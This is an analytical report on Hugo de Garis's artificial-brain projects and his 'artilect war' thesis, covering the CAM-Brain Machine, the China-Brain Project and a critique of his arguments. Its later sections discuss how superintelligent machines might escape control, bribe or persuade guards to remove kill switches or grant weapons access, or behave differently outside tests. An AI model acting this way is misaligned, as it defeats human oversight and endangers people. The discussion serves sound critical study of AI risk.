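According to de Garis, Starlab bought a CBM in early 2000 for $0.5 million and received it that summer. The building lacked adequate air conditioning, and the power often went off when someone turned the machine on. The designers had stated that the CBM drew only about a kilowatt, less than many electric kettles, so either the wiring was very poor or the machine needed more power than they had stated. De Garis suspected that these failures convinced de Brouwer that the CBM was a dud. Starlab then moved to a much larger building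 with proper cooling and wiring, where de Garis says the machine worked well.

He dates the move to November 2001, which cannot be right, because Starlab had closed five months earlier. He probably meant November 2000.

Meanwhile, de Brouwer had not paid the full price. De Garis recalled that de Brouwer "would explode like a petulant child" at any mention of the contract. Korkin sent him a threatening email and later switched the machine off from Boulder, through the internet connection he used to update its firmware. De Garis never insisted that de Brouwer pay. He had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab, and he wrote that he was not "fully functional" after his second wife's death in January 2000.

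Towards the middle of 2001, Starlab seemed likely to get a bridge loan, part of which would have paid Korkin. De Garis left for his summer conferences expecting the machine to be running when he returned, but the lab went bankrupt. A forum post by christaltman, *Can sensory apparatuses unlock the secrets of the deep future at Starlab*, gives the closing date as 12 June and puts the staff at more than 100 scientists.

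De Garis wrote that he had seen the machine run for only about a month. He counted four CBMs in the world: one in Japan, two in Europe and one that Korkin kept in the United States. By the summer of 2002 he assumed that the machines in Japan and Europe were sitting unused and that Korkin was perhaps playing with his. He doesn't say who owned the second European machine.

### How reliable is de Garis's account?

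De Garis wrote his account a year after the bankruptcy, while he was looking for money to build a successor. He admitted to "rather bitter feelings" towards both men and blamed them for the CBM's demise. A funder would also worry less about a quarrel over a bill than about a flaw in the method. But he volunteered unflattering details about himself, such as his reluctance to confront de Brouwer because of his own investment.

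Neither Korkin nor de Brouwer appears to have published his side. The closest Korkin came is an interview in *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, which doesn't mention the dispute. He explained that ATR owned the intellectual rights and had licensed Genobyte to build the machines and sell them to others. "We actually possess all the know-how," he added. This supports de Garis's complaint that the project depended on one man, but it doesn't show who was right about the bill.

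The recollections of a former resident who shared a suite with de Garis support the claim that Starlab was short of money. In *Starlab singularity and nuclear armageddon* (2023), the resident recalls that the lab "came up short on research grants" and that he personally asked the US president for a million dollars. He also claims that a European Union grant of one million euros, nearly twice the CBM's price at the exchange rate of the time, paid for part of the machine. If he is right, either the grant also covered other costs or Starlab could have paid Korkin and didn't. But the memoir is promotional in tone, and settling the matter would require the grant records.

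Starlab kept recruiting almost to the end. Graps (2002), in *Re: the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, recalled that the lab wanted to interview her to manage a robotic telescope that would look for planets. She asked to wait a couple of months, and the company folded two months later. The Barcelona branch survived as an independent company.

The 2001 papers on the first hardware results name no evolved circuit, so they also fit the account that the machine barely ran. The run time they report matches the "breath taking" speed de Garis remembered. Some of those results may have come from ATR's machine, which researchers had used since December 1999.

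### What if Starlab had paid the bill?

Paying Korkin would have solved only one of the project's problems, although de Garis believed that an artificial brain "could have happened in 2001/2002". If he was right, the dispute and the bankruptcy stopped the project shortly before it would have succeeded.

The unpaid balance on the machine was too small to have caused Starlab's bankruptcy. Even at a modest $50,000 a year each, the salaries of the lab's 100 scientists would have used up the machine's full price in about five weeks. De Garis would therefore soon have needed a new employer anyway, and he could not have gone back to his old laboratory at ATR, which had closed on schedule.

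De Garis mentions no dispute over ATR's own CBM, and ATR had kept artificial brains on its research agenda. Yet he reports no progress there either, which he attributes to Korkin's absence. This suggests that even a CBM that had been paid for needed Korkin to remain useful.

The hardware was another weak point, because Xilinx had discontinued the CBM's chip. That did not end the project in 2001, but a successor would have required a new design. De Garis didn't see this as a serious objection, because chips were improving so quickly that he expected to build a new machine every five years. But the first CBM had taken three years from contract to research use, so at the same pace a replacement started in June 2001 would have been ready in mid-2004.

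Evolvability was a more basic problem, since nobody knew how complicated a function a module could learn. The group's published circuits were small and had evolved mostly in software. Paying the bill would have helped most with this problem. With a year of uninterrupted access, the group could have run thousands of evolutions and found out what its modules could do, which would have been useful even if the results were disappointing.

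More machine time would not have supplied a design for the brain. In the profile *Hugo de Garis*, de Garis said, "We still haven’t a clue how the brain works." He thought humanity would probably have to wait a decade or two before it could scan the brain, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim about 2001 or 2002. The developers told Bioprocess Online in 1999 that they couldn't predict exactly how their brain would perform once they connected it to the kitten.

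So the dispute deprived the project of its best chance to test the CBM properly, but the project probably would not have built an artificial brain anyway. If the bill had been paid and funding had continued for another year or two, the project would likely have produced a larger collection of tested modules and perhaps some small systems made of them.

### Quantum algorithms in Utah

De Garis became an associate professor at Utah State University. By the summer of 2002 he and his research assistants had learned to program Xilinx chips themselves. He never again wanted to depend on someone who "could kill a decade's work" by cutting off his access to a machine.

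His group also began working on quantum algorithms. A quantum computer can process a combination, or superposition, of all possible N-bit strings at once. De Garis claimed that his group had found algorithms that measured the fitness of all 2ᴺ chromosomes simultaneously. This would remove the need to breed better chromosomes over many generations, and he predicted that quantum computing would "largely kill off" evolutionary computing.

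The difficulty is that measuring the quantum computer's state gives only one of the strings. Unless the algorithm has first made good strings more probable, the result is no better than a random guess. Lov Grover published an algorithm in 1996 that makes them more probable, but it takes many steps. If one string in a trillion is good enough, random guessing needs about a trillion attempts and Grover's algorithm needs about a million steps. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only check whether a string is good enough.

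A million steps is far fewer than a trillion, but a typical CBM run tested only 10,000 chromosomes. A genetic algorithm can succeed with so few because it builds on partial successes, which Grover's algorithm does not use. Quantum computers in 2002 also had only a few quantum bits, while a single CBM chromosome had 91,008 ordinary bits. De Garis's idea was an interesting research topic, but it offered no practical way to build a brain in the near future.

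### The China-Brain Project

De Garis then moved to China, first to Wuhan University and later to Xiamen University. There he returned to evolved modules with a four-year plan to build China's first artificial brain between 2008 and 2011. *The China-Brain Project*, written by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues in October 2008, reports the results of the first six months.

Accounts of the budget differ. An early announcement gave de Garis's grant as 3 million RMB, about $430,000 at the time, for a brain of roughly 15,000 modules. The October 2008 report gives 10.5 million RMB, or about $1.5 million, for 10,000 to 50,000 modules over the same four years. The smaller figure was probably the initial grant and the larger one the total after other funders joined. The report mentions financial support from Fujian province, where Xiamen is, but doesn't break down the total, so this is a guess.

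The project kept the basic idea of CAM-Brain but changed nearly everything else.

| | CAM-Brain, about 2000 | China-Brain plan, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Up to 64,640 | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Connections | One-bit signals, no weights | Evolved weights |
| Inputs per module | About 180 | 10,800 in the face detector |
| Computer for the finished brain | CBM, $0.5 million | A PC or a cluster of 10 to 20 PCs |
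| Robot | Kitten, only in simulation | NAO, a commercial two-legged robot, about $20,000 |
| Source of movements | Evolution | The robot's own software |
| Team | 16 people proposed | About 20 people |

The new modules could take in a small colour photograph. A 60 × 60 pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 10,800 numbers, and each went to its own input neuron. Connecting every neuron to every other would have required more than 100 million connections, so the group gave each neuron a list of the neurons it connected to. The genetic algorithm changed the weights and added or cut connections at random. De Garis and colleagues called this model Parcone, short for "partially connected neural evolutionary".

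They first tried to recognise faces, using five photographs of each of six people, taken from different angles. To evolve a detector for one person, they used three photographs of that person as positive examples and three of each of two other people as negative ones. The detector then responded strongly to the other two photographs of the first person. This was a better test than most of the CAM-Brain circuits had, but it was incomplete because the report gives no results for the three people whose photographs they had not used to evolve the detector. It might have responded just as strongly to those people.

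The group also evolved detectors for shoes and mobile phones. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time, and a face detector rejected shoes as often. The researchers considered this very promising for a brain with thousands of detectors. But with an error rate of 5 per cent, a brain with 1,000 detectors would produce about 50 false alarms for every object it saw. The brain architects would have had to find a way to choose among the detectors that responded, which the group had already said "might not be trivial" for handwritten letters.

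Running the brain had become much easier. In the group's tests, an ordinary PC could calculate the outputs of tens of thousands of dummy modules 25 times a second. Each module had about 1,000 connections with meaningless weights. In 2000, similar work had required a custom machine from a single supplier, and even the CBM could update a full brain only one and a half times a second. The researchers still wanted special hardware for evolution, and were trying to evolve a module in about a second with three FPGA boards. If that worked, a robot could evolve a new detector whenever it saw an unfamiliar object.

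The group gave up on evolving movement. The NAO robot came with a program called Choregraphe for controlling its 25 motors, so they decided to use that instead. This was sensible, but it meant that evolved modules would do only half of the work de Garis had planned for them in the kitten. The modules would recognise things, while routines written by people would move the robot.

In October 2008 most of the remaining work was still only planned. The software for connecting modules was due to be written in November, and the first "micro-brain" would have about a dozen modules. Brains of 10, 20, 50 and 100 modules would follow in the second year. De Garis had announced almost the same sequence in January 1999. A language team that included the AI researcher Ben Goertzel hoped to have the robot obeying simple spoken commands by March 2009. Another team was supposed to give the robot some self-awareness,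 but was still considering what this would involve.

De Garis also revived his idea of a national programme. He wanted China to set up an Artificial Brain Administration modelled on NASA, with thousands of scientists and engineers. He expected artificial brains to be the world's biggest industry by about 2030.

De Garis retired in 2010, before the four years were up. The documented results are the Parcone software and a few detectors, and no account of a working brain with thousands of modules appears to have followed. Without later results, we can't say exactly where the project got stuck. But the problems he blamed for the failure in Brussels can't explain the outcome in Xiamen, where he had money, a team of 20, standard computers and a more flexible type of neuron. As in 2001, there was still no design for the brain as a whole.

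### What happened to the method?

While de Garis was evolving networks, other researchers were training them by gradient descent, the method that produced today's capable AI systems. Gradient descent starts with a network whose weights are mostly random. After each test, the computer calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process. A procedure called backpropagation makes the calculation efficient, even for a very large network.

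A genetic algorithm gets much less information from each test than gradient descent does. After testing a candidate with a 91,008-bit chromosome, the CBM had a single score, which didn't show which bits had helped or hurt. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight. This advantage grows with the size of the network, and today's large language models have billions of weights.

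Backpropagation was already well known in the 1990s. Buller and colleagues conceded in 1999 that other neural networks could recognise handwriting and drive cars, and the best-known examples were trained this way. But the CBM could not have used backpropagation directly, because gradient descent needs small changes in a setting to cause small changes in the output. In a CoDi module, a growth instruction is either on or off, and a spike either occurs or doesn't.

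Evolvable hardware remains a small research field, and some of its aims are now pursued with gradient descent. In *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) explain that evolution scales badly because it has to repeat the entire search for each new circuit, and because larger circuits need longer chromosomes, which make the search harder. They wanted circuits that could assemble and repair themselves, so they made digital logic gradual during training.

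The trick works with the "exclusive or" example from the beginning of this report, whose perfect string was 0110. Suppose the third bit, which gives the output for the inputs 1 and 0, may be any number between 0 and 1, and is currently 0.5. The inputs may also be in between, say 0.9 and 0.2. The output is then an average of the four table entries, weighted by how closely the inputs match each case:

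0.1 × 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.38

Raising the third entry to 0.6 raises the output to about 0.45. The computer can therefore calculate which way to move the entry, and by how much, without trying a random flip. After training, it rounds every entry to 0 or 1, which produces an ordinary digital circuit.

Barylli and colleagues train a small neural network to adjust a gate's table using information from the gates connected to it, rather than training each circuit separately in this way. Once trained, the network can configure a circuit of 252 gates without further gradient descent. On inputs held back from training, the circuits reversed the order of 12 bits perfectly. They got 96 per cent of the output bits right when adding two six-bit numbers and 84 per cent when multiplying them, which is about two wrong bits in each 12-bit product. When the researchers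 flipped bits in the tables, the circuits recovered almost completely. The repairs are impressive, but an engineer can easily design a multiplier that makes no mistakes, so the method is still far from replacing ordinary circuit design.

Cellular automata have changed in a similar way. In CAM-Brain, people wrote the rules and evolution supplied the growth instructions. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is itself a small neural network, which gradient descent trains until the cells jointly perform a task. *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata* (Béna, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) describes one that multiplies matrices, or grids of numbers. Each cell has some values that change during the calculation and others that stay fixed and set the cell's role, much as the cell types in a CoDi module stayed fixed after growth.

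Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so Béna and colleagues could use their automaton to emulate a small network that recognises handwritten digits. De Garis's group had hoped to recognise handwritten letters with about ten evolved modules, but never published a working version. Béna and colleagues ran their experiments on a single commercial graphics processor and describe the results as a first step. For each new task, a person still has to assemble the fixed parts that mark the inputs, the outputs and the type of calculation, which is a small version of the brain architect's role.

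## What is an artilect, and why did de Garis think it might destroy humanity?

An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is de Garis's word for a machine vastly more intelligent than people. In 1989 he used the word for a machine that could think, and he worried about the kind that could redesign itself. By 2001 he used it for a "godlike" machine with trillions of trillions of times the capacity of a human brain. He expected the question of whether to build such machines to dominate 21st-century politics. He called this question "species dominance" because the answer would determine whether humans or artilects were the dominant species.

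De Garis thought artilects might destroy humanity because nobody could be sure how they would treat people. He never claimed that they definitely would.

### How the idea developed

Most of the idea is older than the CAM-Brain project. De Garis wrote the essay *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) in May 1989, while he was still working towards his doctorate. He compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about the consequences of splitting the uranium atom. Unlike a bomb, he wrote, an artilect would have its own intelligence. Its signals would travel a million times faster than those in a brain, and it could add as many components as it liked. It could also run "Darwinian experiments" on itself and keep the changes that worked. Each improvement would help it find the next, until it saw people as we see mice.

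De Garis later based his warning partly on two engineering ideas from the 1996 paper on CAM-Brain. In it, he projected the speed and density of electronics years ahead and praised evolution for producing systems that nobody needed to understand. At the time, he saw both as reasons to expect an artificial brain. By 2001 he had extended the projection down to single atoms and saw the lack of understanding as a reason to fear the result.

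The new version appears in two texts from 2001. De Garis briefly summarized it in February, while he was at Starlab, in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001). He made the full argument in a book draft, *The Artilect War* (2001), which has his Utah address on the title page. ETC Books published the book in 2005. Three years later, he condensed the argument into a conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, and referred readers to the book for details. In the paper, he treats the "Cyborgs", people who want to become artilects themselves, as a possible third camp, whereas in the 2001 draft he had mostly counted them among the supporters of artilects.

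| Version | Source of the machine's power | Why it might kill people | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 essay | Fast signals, unlimited size, self-redesign | Its "moral circuits" change, and materials run short | 20 to 50 years later |
| 2001 draft | The same, plus one bit per atom and quantum computing | It regards people as pests, or doesn't care about them | Probably after 2050 |
| 2008 paper | The same, with a more robust type of quantum computer | It regards people as pests | This century |

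### The argument

The first half of de Garis's argument has three premises.

1. Physics allows machines with a capacity vastly greater than the brain's.
2. Some people will build such machines.
3. Nobody can guarantee that the machines will treat humans well.

If all three premises are true, building artilects means accepting some risk of human extinction. The premises don't show how large the risk is. In the second half of the argument, de Garis predicts a war between people who accept the risk and people who don't.

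### Does physics allow an artilect?

De Garis started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. He expected this trend to continue until about 2020, when a single atom would store one bit, representing 1 in a high-energy state and 0 in its normal state. An apple contains roughly a trillion trillion (10²⁴) atoms, and he assumed that each could switch in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second.

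Circuits this dense would normally explode from their own heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer had found in the 1960s that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. An AND gate, for example, erases information because it takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and the outputs always reveal what the inputs were. A computer made of such gates could calculate an answer, copy it and then run backwards to its starting state, in principle with almost no heat. De Garis concluded that computers could then be solid blocks of any size, and gave an asteroid of 10⁴⁰ atoms as an example.

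The calculation behind "trillions of trillions of times" is short:

brain: 10¹⁵ connections × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bit flips per second

artilect: 10⁴⁰ atoms × 10¹⁵ flips per second = 10⁵⁵ bit flips per second

ratio: 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10³⁹

The result is 10³⁹. De Garis wrote 10⁴⁰, which is a small error at this scale, but his figures also differ from one text to another.

| Text and machine | Atoms | Flips per second, as printed | Flips per second, recalculated | Times the brain, recalculated |
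|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 essay, asteroid | 10³⁶ | 10⁵⁵ | 10⁵¹ | 10³⁵ |
| 2001 draft, asteroid | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁵⁵ | 10⁵⁵ | 10³⁹ |
| 2008 paper, hand-held | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁹ | 10²³ |
| 2008 paper, asteroid | not stated | 10⁵² | – | 10³⁶ |

The 2008 paper seems to contradict itself, giving 10²⁴ times the human level in a heading and 10³⁶ times in the text below it. The first number roughly fits the hand-held machine, and the second fits the asteroid.

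The figure of 10⁴⁰ atoms is reasonable. A kilogram of rock contains about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms, so 10⁴⁰ would make an asteroid only about six kilometres across, and de Garis imagined some that were hundreds of kilometres across. But he overestimated when he suggested that the asteroid belt might provide 10⁵⁰ atoms. The whole belt has fewer than 10⁴⁷, and 10⁵⁰ is roughly the number in the Earth.

Heat is a much bigger problem. If every flip erased a bit at room temperature, 10⁵⁵ flips per second would release at least as much power as 75 million suns. A six-kilometre asteroid at that temperature can radiate only about 57 billion watts, so no more than one flip in 5 × 10²³ could erase a bit. That would be extremely hard to achieve, because real circuits make errors and correcting them erases information.

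But the premise doesn't depend on reversible computing. An asteroid that erased a bit with every flip, using Landauer's minimum energy each time, could still make about 2 × 10³¹ flips per second without overheating. That is two thousand trillion times the brain's rate. Even if each flip used a million times the minimum energy, the asteroid would be two billion times as fast as the brain.

An artilect's size would also limit how fast it could think. De Garis said that an artilect would think at least a million times faster than a person because electronic signals travel a million times faster than nerve signals. But his asteroid-sized artilect would be about 40,000 times as wide as a brain, so a signal would cross it only about 25 times as fast as a nerve signal crosses a brain. The full million-fold advantage would apply only to thoughts that involve a small part of the machine.

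His date was wrong too. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but they needed laboratory equipment kept at a very low temperature, and ordinary memory chips still use many atoms per bit. De Garis also claimed that quantum computing would make his numbers far too low, but measuring a quantum computer gives only one result.

### Is capacity the same as intelligence?

This calculation treats all bit flips the same, whether they belong to a mathematical proof or to random noise. De Garis conceded that speed and size do not automatically produce intelligence, but called them prerequisites. In 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's 10¹⁶ flips per second but "far from being intelligent by human standards". His own project had the same problem, since the CAM-Brain Machine had room for 75 million neurons but the best-tested circuit his group published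 was a one-bit memory.

De Garis replied that neuroscience would provide the missing knowledge. He expected molecule-sized tools to show how the brain's circuits produce intelligence, and engineers to copy those circuits. Some critics, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that a conscious mind needs more than computation. De Garis was open to this, but pointed out that nature builds intelligent, conscious beings out of ordinary molecules. He expected science to find and use whatever else was needed.

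This is a good argument that a machine could match a human. Such a machine would already be formidable if it ran a million times faster. De Garis calculated that it could do the work of a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds.

The argument doesn't show that a machine could be trillions of trillions of times *smarter*, because no scale of intelligence gives such a number a clear meaning. De Garis suggested plotting people's IQs against features of their brains and extending the line, but there is no reason to assume the line continues so far beyond any known brain. He also estimated that an artilect could produce 10²⁰ times humanity's total knowledge every second, assuming that knowledge grows in proportion to bit flips. But much of what people know comes from experiments, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten a year-long drug trial.

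Another of his estimates is more useful because it counts brains, which people know to be intelligent. If simulating a neuron takes a trillion bits and a brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, an asteroid of 10⁴⁰ bits could hold 10¹⁸ simulated brains. However, the estimate covers only memory and assumes that someone knows how to write the simulation.

De Garis's first premise is plausible in a much weaker form than the one he preferred, and his argument doesn't need the largest numbers. A machine could be dangerous if it planned and persuaded somewhat better than people do, and nothing in physics appears to rule that out.

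### Will anyone build one?

De Garis expected some people to build artilects out of curiosity or something close to religious awe. But he thought money and military rivalry would drive their development even without these enthusiasts. He predicted that talking computers, cleaning robots and teaching machines would become the world's largest industry, and that each new model would have to be smarter than the last. The United States and China would each fear the other might build better robot soldiers.

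He had made the military argument in 1989, but he was more hopeful about a ban then. He thought a basic world government, which could enforce a ban, might be possible within a generation. By 2001 he no longer expected a world government in the next few decades, and he considered it almost impossible to stop the development of artilects.

A reader of de Garis's website asked why engineers couldn't stop earlier, by building useful machines that remained under control and destroying any that recognised themselves in a mirror. De Garis replied that many people would regard this as murder, and that the reader underestimated the desire to create a higher form of life. His reply explains why some people would object to the plan, but not why it would fail.

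His economic argument is a better answer. If each improvement is small, useful and profitable, companies and armies have no obvious place to stop. But demand for better cleaning robots doesn't imply demand for an intelligent machine the size of an asteroid. Someone would have to decide to build one and pay for it. De Garis thought isolated individuals were unlikely to have the equipment, so the builder would probably be a large organisation, which a government could find and regulate much more easily than a person working alone. The second premise is therefore convincing for machines somewhat smarter than people but speculative for the giant ones.

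### Could anyone guarantee that artilects would be benign?

The first of de Garis's two reasons for doubt came from his own work. He believed that only evolution could produce anything as complex as an artilect, but his group couldn't explain how even its small motion detector worked. A brain made of thousands of such circuits would be much harder to understand, and an advanced artilect would keep evolving at electronic speed. He thought even the artilect might not understand its own behavior.

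His second reason was that a far superior mind might not value people. A mosquito is more intricate than anything 20th-century engineers could build, but we swat it without a second thought. In the 1989 essay, the artilects might remove humans as the "hungriest" of the inferior species if materials became scarce. In the 2001 draft, they might kill people as pests, or for no reason at all. In an interview from his years at Xiamen, de Garis told Bruno Bayley of Vice that artilects might get rid of the Earth's oxygen because it damaged their circuits. People would die as a side effect, much as bacteria die when someone walks across a carpet. This is the most convincing of the three versions because the artilects would only need a goal that conflicts with human survival, even if they weren't hostile to people.

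#### Unpredictable behavior and predictable aims

We can know what someone is trying to do without being able to predict how they'll do it. A beginner can't foresee a chess champion's moves, but can be confident that the champion will try to win. The same was true of de Garis's modules. Nobody knew how the evolved timer worked, but it produced the right pattern because evolution had selected it for that. Engineers might likewise select machines for kindness over many generations and get kind machines they didn't understand.

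De Garis's best reply, in the 1989 essay, is that every machine must have some top-level structures that guide everything else, and it has nothing higher by which to judge them. An artilect that changed those structures would therefore have no standard for deciding whether the change was an improvement. In biology the only standard is survival, and he suspected that artilects might end up with the same one. Concern for people would then last only if it helped artilects survive.

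De Garis assumed that an artilect would let its highest aims change at random, which is the weak point in his reply. A machine that cared about people would have a reason to protect that aim, because a version of itself that stopped caring might harm them. His reply works better if many artilects compete and reproduce, because the ones that survive and copy themselves most successfully would become more common, whatever their aims. De Garis discussed reproduction among artilects, but he didn't distinguish this case from that of a single artilect changing its own aims.

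A machine selected for kindness might be kind in every test but behave differently in a new situation. The same uncertainty applied to the motion detector, which the group tested with only one moving line. De Garis imagined supporters of artilects proposing factory tests, and opponents replying that a machine might suddenly become far more intelligent during a test and escape control.

The concern doesn't depend on genetic algorithms. Gradient descent also produces systems whose inner workings their builders don't fully understand.

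#### Rules, switches and trust

Readers sent de Garis several proposals for keeping artilects safe. One was based on Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots had to obey laws against harming humans.

| Proposal | De Garis's reply |
|---|---|
| Build respect for humans into the first machines, as Asimov did in his stories | Engineers can't control evolved circuits this way, mutations would change the rules, and a smart artilect could remove them |
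| Attach a bomb or a kill switch | A network has no single switch, people may depend on it, and the artilect could bribe someone to remove the threat |
| Give the machines no access to weapons | A smart artilect could get access through bribes, threats or persuasion, and one cut off from the world would be useless |
| Trust them, since humans evolved beyond apes without wanting to exterminate them | Trust provides no certainty, and people slaughter cows and pigs without much concern |

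De Garis's replies about switches and weapons are strong. An artilect that could cure cancer could offer a great deal to anyone guarding it, and people would hesitate to shut down a network that ran their economy. Both forms of control would weaken as the machines became more useful.

De Garis's reply to Asimov is less complete. A machine that can remove its respect for humans won't necessarily want to, just as most parents wouldn't want a pill that made them stop loving their children. De Garis also needed to claim that mutations would change the machine's values against its will. That could happen if artilects evolve blindly, but he didn't show that blind evolution is the only way they could improve.

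The example of the apes supports de Garis. People have pushed the other great apes towards extinction, partly by clearing their forests for farmland, and most of those people had nothing against apes.

De Garis wasn't consistent about how much humans could know about artilects' minds. He said humans could no more imagine an artilect's thoughts than a mouse could imagine ours. Yet he also predicted that artilects would probably be curious, find people boring and leave the Earth. If their minds are unknowable, these predictions are guesses, and so is his prediction that they would regard us as pests. His argument therefore supports only the conclusion that nobody can rule out extermination.

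### How likely did he think extermination was?

De Garis gave no probability that artilects would exterminate humanity. When a reader asked whether humanity had more urgent problems, he answered that the chance of extermination "may be remote, but we cannot exclude the possibility". Elsewhere in the draft he called it plausible that artilects would ignore people and leave the planet. He told Bayley that he rejected "the Terminator scenario" of humans fighting machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines were smart enough. He was much more confident that humans would go to war with each other.

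De Garis expected opponents of artilects to argue that no risk of human extinction was acceptable, and that the only way to eliminate the risk was never to build the machines. But the size of the risk matters. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000, without counting future generations. "We cannot exclude the possibility" applies to both risks, though the first would justify far more drastic measures. The zero-risk rule also ignores the lives that advanced machines might save, for example with the cancer cure that de Garis imagined an artilect offering as a bribe.

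The largest gap is that he proposed no method for making artilects safe. He wanted a public debate, and in 2008 he urged philosophers to create a field called "artilect ethics" to study questions such as the rights of artilects. An engineer would not learn from either how to select for benign aims, test for them safely or notice when they changed.

De Garis considered examining evolved circuits but dismissed the idea. In the 2001 draft, he wrote that someone might be able to trace a single module's behavior step by step, but that this would be tedious and wouldn't help anyone design other modules. For safety, though, the purpose of tracing a circuit would be to predict how it would behave in untested situations. Without such understanding, humanity could only ban artilects or accept a risk that nobody could measure.

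## Why did de Garis expect a war that kills billions, and does the argument hold?

De Garis expected a war because he thought some people would insist on building artilects, others would rather kill the builders than accept any risk of extinction, and both sides would see the fight coming. He estimated the death toll by extending a graph of past wars. He had the idea by August 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised a *Wired* interview with him for a mailing list.

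De Garis explains fairly well why the two sides might come to fear each other, but much less convincingly why anyone would start a war that killed half of humanity to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

### The three camps

Cosmists want to build artilects and accept the risk that the machines might exterminate humanity. Terrans oppose building them, by force if necessary. Cyborgists want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis usually called this last group "Cyborgs", but Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, uses the clearer name "Cyborgists". De Garis admitted he had chosen the other two names to favour the Cosmists. "Cosmist" comes from "cosmos", while "Terran" comes from the Latin word for earth and suggests people who look inward.

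#### The case for building

De Garis considered the "big picture" the Cosmists' strongest argument. A human life lasts about 80 years, on a planet that circles one of 200 billion stars in one of billions of galaxies. People can never explore much of this universe, but an immortal artilect could. He also expected Cosmism to serve as a religion for people who can't believe in the traditional ones, because its gods would obey the laws of physics and its followers could build them. He thought people would grow bored once the whole world was rich, and would want a new goal.

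De Garis illustrated the case with a story about an alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago and finds only bacteria. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell, and so there is never an Einstein or a Beethoven. De Garis argued that if this would be a tragedy, then so would a decision to stop evolution at the human level.

The story is a good argument for allowing something new to exist, but it does little to justify accepting the loss of what already exists, because bacteria survived the rise of animals and still far outnumber us. To justify that loss, de Garis wrote that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion human beings, so the death of eight billion people would hardly matter in comparison. If a being's value did grow with its computing power, a large data centre would already be worth more than the people who run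 it, based on his own estimate of the brain's speed. He never explained why value should grow this way.

#### The case against

The Terrans' main argument is self-defence. They say nobody can honestly call the risk of artilects turning on people acceptable, because nobody can calculate it. De Garis also expected Terrans to instinctively fear anything so different from themselves. He wrote that if billions of people lived with that fear, they would have a reason to remove its source, even if the fear was unfounded.

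The Terrans' best argument is that Cosmists would be gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. This objection holds even if the risk is small and artilects would be as magnificent as the Cosmists hope. De Garis put it in an angry speech in which the Terrans threaten any Cosmist colony in space: "If your colonies declare political independence, we will nuke you."

#### The case for joining the machines

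Cyborgists want to become gods rather than watch them. Some also claim that the war could be prevented if everyone became an artilect, because there would be no humans left for the artilects to threaten and no one left to object.

De Garis had considered this path for himself, but he thought that if he grew into an artilect the size of an asteroid, the original human part would be a negligible fraction of the whole, and his old self would in a sense have died. He concluded that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child. His worry is reasonable for very large and sudden changes but weaker for small ones, since people change a great deal between childhood and old age and still regard themselves as the same person.

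### The route to war

The fullest version of the scenario is in the 2001 book draft, where de Garis describes roughly the following steps.

1. Household robots and talking computers improve every year, and ordinary people begin to ask how smart the machines will get.
2. As the machines approach human ability, extremists sabotage the companies that make them and assassinate their leaders.
3. Something goes badly wrong. A household robot might poison its owners, for example, or military robots might escape control.
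4. The public demands a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations tries to impose one.
5. Cosmists go underground or flee, and arm themselves.
6. Terrans find them and attack before the artilects are ready, and the Cosmists strike back.

He expected the fourth step to be slow because the world economy would depend on smart machines. A country such as Japan might refuse a ban if its neighbours could take over its markets, and other countries might respond with an embargo. But he thought further accidents would eventually persuade every government to accept a ban. Terran states would then dismiss Cosmists from universities and spy on them at home.

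De Garis labelled the next, more exotic part of the story as speculation. A few hundred Cosmists set up a colony in the asteroid belt, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They test new members with truth drugs. While some colonists build artilects, others develop weapons small enough to hide, such as microscopic machines that destroy brains or eat plants. When the Terrans discover the colony and threaten to destroy it, the colonists threaten the Earth in return.

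De Garis gave a different ending in his 2008 paper. Terrans seize control of the world government he expected by about 2050 and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgists by the million. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments, so they know the attack is coming and fight back at once.

Both versions depend on what de Garis called a "time window", the period when artilects are still unbuilt or weak and the Terrans face only human enemies. In a reply to a reader, he gave the Terrans at least a 50-50 chance of winning a war in that period, compared with no chance against advanced artilects. Scholars of international relations call this kind of war preventive. A side that expects to be weaker later has a real reason to fight now, and historians often list Germany's fear of Russian rearmament among the causes of the First World War.

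#### How much has to go right for the forecast?

The war could happen only if machines improve at a moderate speed. De Garis conceded that if a machine suddenly improved itself beyond human control, the debate would become irrelevant, because nobody would have time to fight over it. If progress stalled, people would lose interest. He assumed that scientists would work out how the brain functions piece by piece over many decades, which would leave time for political movements to form.

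He was also unclear about who would be fighting. He often asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, and they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be, but people who attend a talk on artilects are not a random sample of the public. He also wrote that most people would eventually side with the Terrans, and his scenario pits nearly the entire Earth against a few hundred colonists.

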